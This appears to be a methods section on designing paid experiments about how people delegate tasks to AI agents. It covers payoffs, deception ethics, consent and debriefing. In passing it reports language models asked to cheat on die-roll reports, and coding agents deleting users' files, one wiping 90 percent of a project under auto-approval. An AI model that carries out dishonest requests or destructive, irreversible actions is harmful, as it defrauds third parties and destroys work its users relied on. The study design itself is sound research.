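Each participant gets fixed pay for the hour and a bonus that starts at $6. The researcher then attaches three consequences to the participant's choices:

- An irreversible error that takes effect, such as a misaddressed email, costs $4 of the bonus, and nothing restores it.
- A reversible error, such as a misfiled invoice, costs no money, but the participant has to find and fix it after the last round. This takes about three minutes.
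- Participants who do the irreversible task by hand also fill in a form for the fictional company's records. The form takes 15 seconds in four rounds, 45 seconds in two and 75 seconds in four. The screen shows its length before the participant chooses.

The researcher uses the form to reintroduce a difference in length that the pilot had removed, but now sets the size of the difference. Both groups get the same mix of forms in random order.

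Suppose a participant values time at $12 an hour, or 20 cents a minute. The forms then cost 5, 15 or 25 cents, and the repair costs 60 cents. If the participant catches half the errors and has no checker, delegating an irreversible task costs 0.1 × 0.5 × $4 = 20 cents on average. Delegating the reversible task costs 3 cents plus the form. The checker halves the cost of errors but doesn't shorten the forms. The table gives the expected cost of a whole session for someone who delegates the irreversible tasks with the longest forms first and makes no mistakes by hand.

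| Irreversible tasks delegated | Expected cost without checker | Expected cost with checker |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.80 | $1.65 |
| Four | **$1.48** | $0.99 |
| Six | $1.52 | **$0.86** |
| All ten | $2.00 | $1.00 |

The cheapest choice is to delegate four of the ten irreversible tasks without the checker and six with it, the numbers used throughout the running example. A participant who delegates two more tasks because of the checker is therefore responding sensibly to the payments. One who delegates all ten is overreacting, though this costs only 14 cents. Such small differences can discourage extreme choices but give participants little reason to work out the best one.

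The best choice also depends on the participant. Without the checker, someone who catches fewer than 26 percent of errors should delegate no irreversible tasks, and someone who catches more than 85 percent should delegate all of them. Someone who values time at only 10 cents a minute should delegate none without the checker and four with it. A pilot can estimate how much people value their time by offering them a few cents to fill in extra forms. The researcher could instead charge a fee of 5, 15 or 25 cents for doing the task by hand, which would cost everyone the same. But the fee suggests to participants that the researcher wants them to delegate.

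Participants should also lose $4 if they send a wrong email themselves. Otherwise, working by hand would be safer in the laboratory than in an office.

A researcher can offer larger amounts on the same budget by paying only some participants. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), participants learned that a random 10 percent of them would receive their earnings from a die-rolling task. In the running example, one participant in ten could play for a $60 bonus and a $40 loss. The average loss is the same, but people who dislike gambling, or who assume they won't be chosen, may respond differently.

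A misaddressed email usually harms the customer more than the sender, and the experiment's loss can reflect this too. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026), participants could instruct an agent to misreport die rolls at a charity's expense. In the running example, the $4 could similarly come out of a donation. The experiment would then measure concern for others as well as caution with one's own money, so a researcher who uses both kinds of loss should randomize them.

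### Delegation experiments with real incentives

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) shows how to build an experiment on delegation around real payments. It reports 13 experiments testing whether people ask machines to cheat for them. More than 8,000 people took part, according to *AI Delegation Increases Dishonest Behavior in People* (Disabled World, 2025), a reprint of a Max Planck Institute summary.

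In the basic task, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results. They earned 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and someone who always reported a six earned 60. In the first experiment, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting through one of three interfaces.

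| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Machine following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Machine trained on examples | Chose one of three datasets: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
| Machine pursuing a goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

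People cheated more when they could get the machine to cheat without telling it exactly how. Köbis and colleagues had predicted this for the dataset and dial conditions, but they had not predicted that honesty would fall from 95 to 75 percent when people gave the machine explicit rules.

The dial may exaggerate the effect, because a participant who set it at random would choose full accuracy one time in seven, while one who picked a dataset at random would choose the honest one one time in three. The main findings also held for a continuous measure based on the reported rolls, but random settings would inflate that measure too.

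In a second experiment with 801 participants, 205 had to report the rolls themselves and the other 596 could choose whether to delegate. About half of those given the choice delegated with each interface, and they were honest at nearly the same rates as in the first experiment. On its own, a comparison of people who chose to delegate would suffer from post-treatment selection. The first experiment avoids this problem by making delegation compulsory, and the two imposed rounds in the running example avoid it for review times.

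The experiments involved no deception. The machines were simple programs that followed the participants' instructions, and the researchers used short animations to explain each interface. In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and the researchers passed the requests for full cheating to language models, with or without an added warning against dishonesty. These tests measure how warnings affect the models, but not whether people would ask for more cheating if they knew about the warning, because participants had already written their requests.

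Köbis and colleagues also tried a more lifelike task, in which participants reported their earnings and paid a 35 percent tax to the Red Cross. Of 993 recruits, they excluded 41 as likely bots and 257 for giving unusable instructions, mostly because they had misunderstood the reporting task. Researchers can therefore lose a quarter of their sample if a realistic task takes too long to understand.

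#### What small payments leave uncertain

Cheating on every roll gained a participant only 25 cents, and Köbis and colleagues call the task low-stakes. More money might make cheating more tempting but also more shameful, and the experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

The $4 loss in the running example raises a similar question, because an employee who sends a customer's details to a stranger can lose far more. Large losses might make people check so carefully that a checker hardly affects them. Larger payments won't necessarily solve this, though. Gneezy (2026), in *Revisiting the commandments of experimental economics*, warns that low pay can crowd out people's own motivation and that high stakes can make them perform worse under pressure.

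The researcher can randomize the stakes to see whether the checker's effect changes with them, but must scale all three consequences together. If only the loss doubled to $8, delegating an irreversible task without the checker would cost 37 cents more than delegating a reversible one, before counting the form. Even the longest form costs only 25 cents, so the best choice would become to delegate no irreversible tasks.

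### The dispute over deception

Psychologists often deceive participants and explain the deception afterward. According to Gneezy, psychological societies limit deception to important studies that can't avoid it. Experimental economists mostly reject it, and the journal *Experimental Economics* doesn't consider studies that use it. Vernon Smith, one of the field's pioneers, justified this rejection on moral grounds, but the more common argument is that people who discover that one researcher lied may not trust the next one.

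Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) reviewed research in psychology in *The Costs of Deception* and defended the ban as "a sensible convention that economists should not abandon". They found that being deceived makes people suspicious and probably changes the decisions of a considerable number of them. But they found little evidence that a laboratory's reputation for deception affects people it hasn't deceived.

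Max Krasnow and colleagues took the opposite view in 2018, writing that "it may be time to end the ban on deceptive methodology." They found that suspicious participants behaved no differently from trusting ones in four common economic tasks. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because they did not randomly assign participants to be suspicious.

Two experiments that randomized deception produced different results. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008, *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*) lied to some participants, told them so and later invited everyone to another study. The deceived participants were less likely to return, and some of those who did made different choices from the undeceived participants. Barrera and Simpson (2012) ran a similar experiment in a social psychology laboratory and found that deception changed what participants believed about researchers but not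 how they behaved in later experiments.

Many researchers take a position between these extremes. Charness, Samek and van de Ven (2021), in *What is considered deception in experimental economics?*, surveyed 788 researchers and 445 students who had taken part in experiments. About half of the researchers considered each of several doubtful practices, such as leaving out relevant information, mostly appropriate if there was no other good way to answer the question. Three quarters of the students said they would take part as often as before, or more often, after learning that a researcher had deceived them. Deception may therefore do little harm to recruitment, but it could still lower data quality, because students who return may no longer take the instructions seriously.

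Participants' distrust can harm delegation experiments more than most others, because the treatment is often only a sentence about a safeguard. A participant who learns that the checker in one study was fake has good reason to doubt the checker in the next.

### Truthful wording for three practices

Experimental economists usually distinguish saying something false from leaving something out. Hersch (2015), in *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban on Deception*, objects that journals reject explicit lies but accept studies that mislead people in other ways. The distinction is still useful because a researcher can often fix an omission by adding a general warning, but must remove a false statement.

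| Practice | What participants may wrongly believe | Truthful wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden operator | A machine chooses every action | "A member of the research team may operate parts of this agent." |
| Unmentioned checker | Nothing checks the agent's work | "The software has features that we will explain only at the end. None of them can lower your bonus." |
| Idle checker described as working | The checker stops mistakes | None for the same promise |

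Venerina and colleagues used a hidden operator and a false description, telling participants that an autonomous AI was analyzing the moral dilemmas. They could have used the wording in the first row, but some participants would then have wondered whether they were conforming to a person. Gneezy describes another solution, which Eckel and Wilson used in a coordination game. Eckel and Wilson told participants that some of their partners would be simulated and paid them only for decisions involving real partners.

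Both groups should see the warning about unmentioned features, because it could make people suspect a hidden safeguard. A pilot can test whether it does by asking people with and without the warning how many of the agent's mistakes they think the software stops.

The nearest truthful alternative to the idle checker is to tell participants the chance that the checker is on, which is a weaker promise. The economist David Cooper has proposed four conditions for permissible deception: the study does no unusual harm, would be prohibitively difficult without deception, includes a proper explanation afterward and is valuable enough to justify the deception. The idle checker fails the second condition because researchers can get the same information from the wrong emails that participants release when the checker is working.

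The consent form in the running example also has to be truthful about the agent. "The agent makes mistakes in some tasks" is true but doesn't reveal that the researcher planned them. The form can add, "This is a research version of an agent. We set its behavior in advance, including its mistakes." Participants may then look for traps, so a pilot should compare catch rates with and without this addition. The form should also state that the customers are fictional and the bonus is real. With a real bonus, the researcher doesn't have to pretend that a stranger will receive the email.

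### Consent, debriefing and suspicion

Before the session, participants need to know how long it takes, how much it pays, how they can lose part of the bonus, and that they cannot lose the fixed pay. They also agree that the researcher will explain some details only at the end. The consent form describes the topic broadly, as "how people work with an AI agent", because participants who saw carelessness mentioned would know what to avoid.

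The questions about suspicion come after the last round and before participants learn about their losses. They start broad so that they don't plant the idea:

1. What do you think this study was about?
2. Did anything about the agent or the instructions seem odd?
3. From 0 to 100 percent, how likely is it that the software worked as we described?

The researcher decides before collecting data what counts as suspicion. For example, participants could count as suspicious if their answer to either of the first two questions says that the checker was fake or that the study was about whether a safeguard makes people careless. Two people who don't know the participant's group read the answers. Someone else first replaces words such as "checker" and "timer" with "feature" so that they don't reveal the group.

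The main analysis includes suspicious participants because the message about the checker can influence who becomes suspicious. Suppose the checker has no effect and 50 of 100 people in each group catch the error. In the checker group, 20 people doubt the message, and 16 of them catch the error because doubters check more carefully. If the researcher drops all 20, the catch rate in that group falls to 34 of 80, or 42.5 percent. If nobody in the other group becomes suspicious, its rate stays at 50 percent, and the checker seems to have made people less careful. The researcher can exclude the doubters in a secondary analysis and warn readers about this bias. If many people in the pilot are suspicious, it is better to rewrite the message before the main experiment.

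*Debriefing* is the explanation participants get at the end. In the running example, it covers the planned error, the random assignment and the checker. Participants can then withdraw their data. The researcher also asks them not to tell future participants about the error.

*On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* points out that online participants who close the browser early miss both the debriefing and the chance to withdraw. Before the first round, the program should save a way to contact each participant through the recruitment platform. It should then send the debriefing to everyone who started, including those who quit.

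### How well the results transfer to real use

Field evidence from 2026 supports some features of the running example. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about 77 percent said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 69 percent were less likely to allow deletions than other actions. In interviews, practitioners also considered whether they could undo an action, and one relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes. Irreversibility seems to matter to experienced users, although Dizon and colleagues found little sign that it mattered to undergraduates.

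The same survey suggests that safeguards affect what people allow. About 82 percent said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55 percent when safeguards limited risky actions. Risk compensation in delegation would produce this pattern, but the answers are self-reports, and granting more permissions in a safe environment can be sensible. The answers also don't show whether the additional risk outweighs the protection.

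Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits on the agent in advance, planned the work with it, occasionally watched it run and reviewed the result afterward. The running example includes only that review. Participants who can't restrict the agent or divide a task into smaller parts may put more effort into the final review than they would at work, or feel less responsible for the outcome.

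The developers also reviewed code more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code for serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, so a checker could lower *v*, the chance that a person catches an error. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large company as the researchers, so these habits may not be typical even of developers.

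#### Users who turn prompts off

Participants in the running example have to respond to every result, but real users can often avoid doing so. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files or could have done so. In 80 of them, automatic approval was among the causes, often because the user had turned on a setting called "YOLO mode" that lets the agent act without asking. One user turned off protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

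People mostly report things that went wrong, so these reports can't be used to estimate how often users turn prompts off or how much more harm results. They do show that an approval prompt's effect depends partly on whether people leave it on. The running example could add a button that releases all remaining results without review. The researcher would compare how many people press the button with and without the checker, and count anyone who presses it as missing any later error.

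Experimenters can also use the reports to set the losses. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the damage was recoverable, 40 percent were at least partly unrecoverable, 29 percent took substantial effort to repair and 31 percent were easy to repair. The running example represents the first two kinds with the $4 loss and the three-minute repair, although three minutes is not much effort. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83 percent of the cases with information about awareness. Silent errors are probably more common than this suggests, since people can't report harm they never discover.

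#### What an hour leaves out

Ten rounds are too few for participants to form habits that develop over weeks. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of the practitioners said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. One interviewee stopped worrying after repeatedly seeing similar requests. Another said they almost gave up reviewing when something was due in three hours. Paid participants have no such deadline and no other work to do.

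Participants also know the laboratory's files are not their own. In the survey, 62 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 59 percent said the same about email or other personal information. Someone who readily delegates emails to fictional customers might never give an agent access to their own inbox.

A longer study could let people use an agent for their own work over four weeks, with the checker randomly assigned at the start. Planned errors must not damage real work, so the agent would prepare the correct result and the software would change one detail in the copy shown for review. Whatever the user decided, only the correct version could take effect. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, which would be a good starting point.

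With ten delegated tasks per working day, one planned error a week would give a 2 percent error rate, much closer to a real agent's than 10 percent. Each person would also supply four observations of *v* instead of one. If the correlation between one person's catches were 0.16, as in the earlier illustration, 34 people in each group would provide about as much information on the average catch rate as 91 people with one error each. Measuring how that rate changes from week to week would take more people.

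The researcher would give up some control in return. Participants would have to consent to planned errors in their own work, which could make them more vigilant for the first few days. The agent would also make unplanned errors. Because people would choose different tasks, the checker could again affect which results there were to review. Requiring everyone to delegate one identical task each week would allow a fair comparison, and the planned error could go in that task. The other tasks would show what people delegate when the files are their own.
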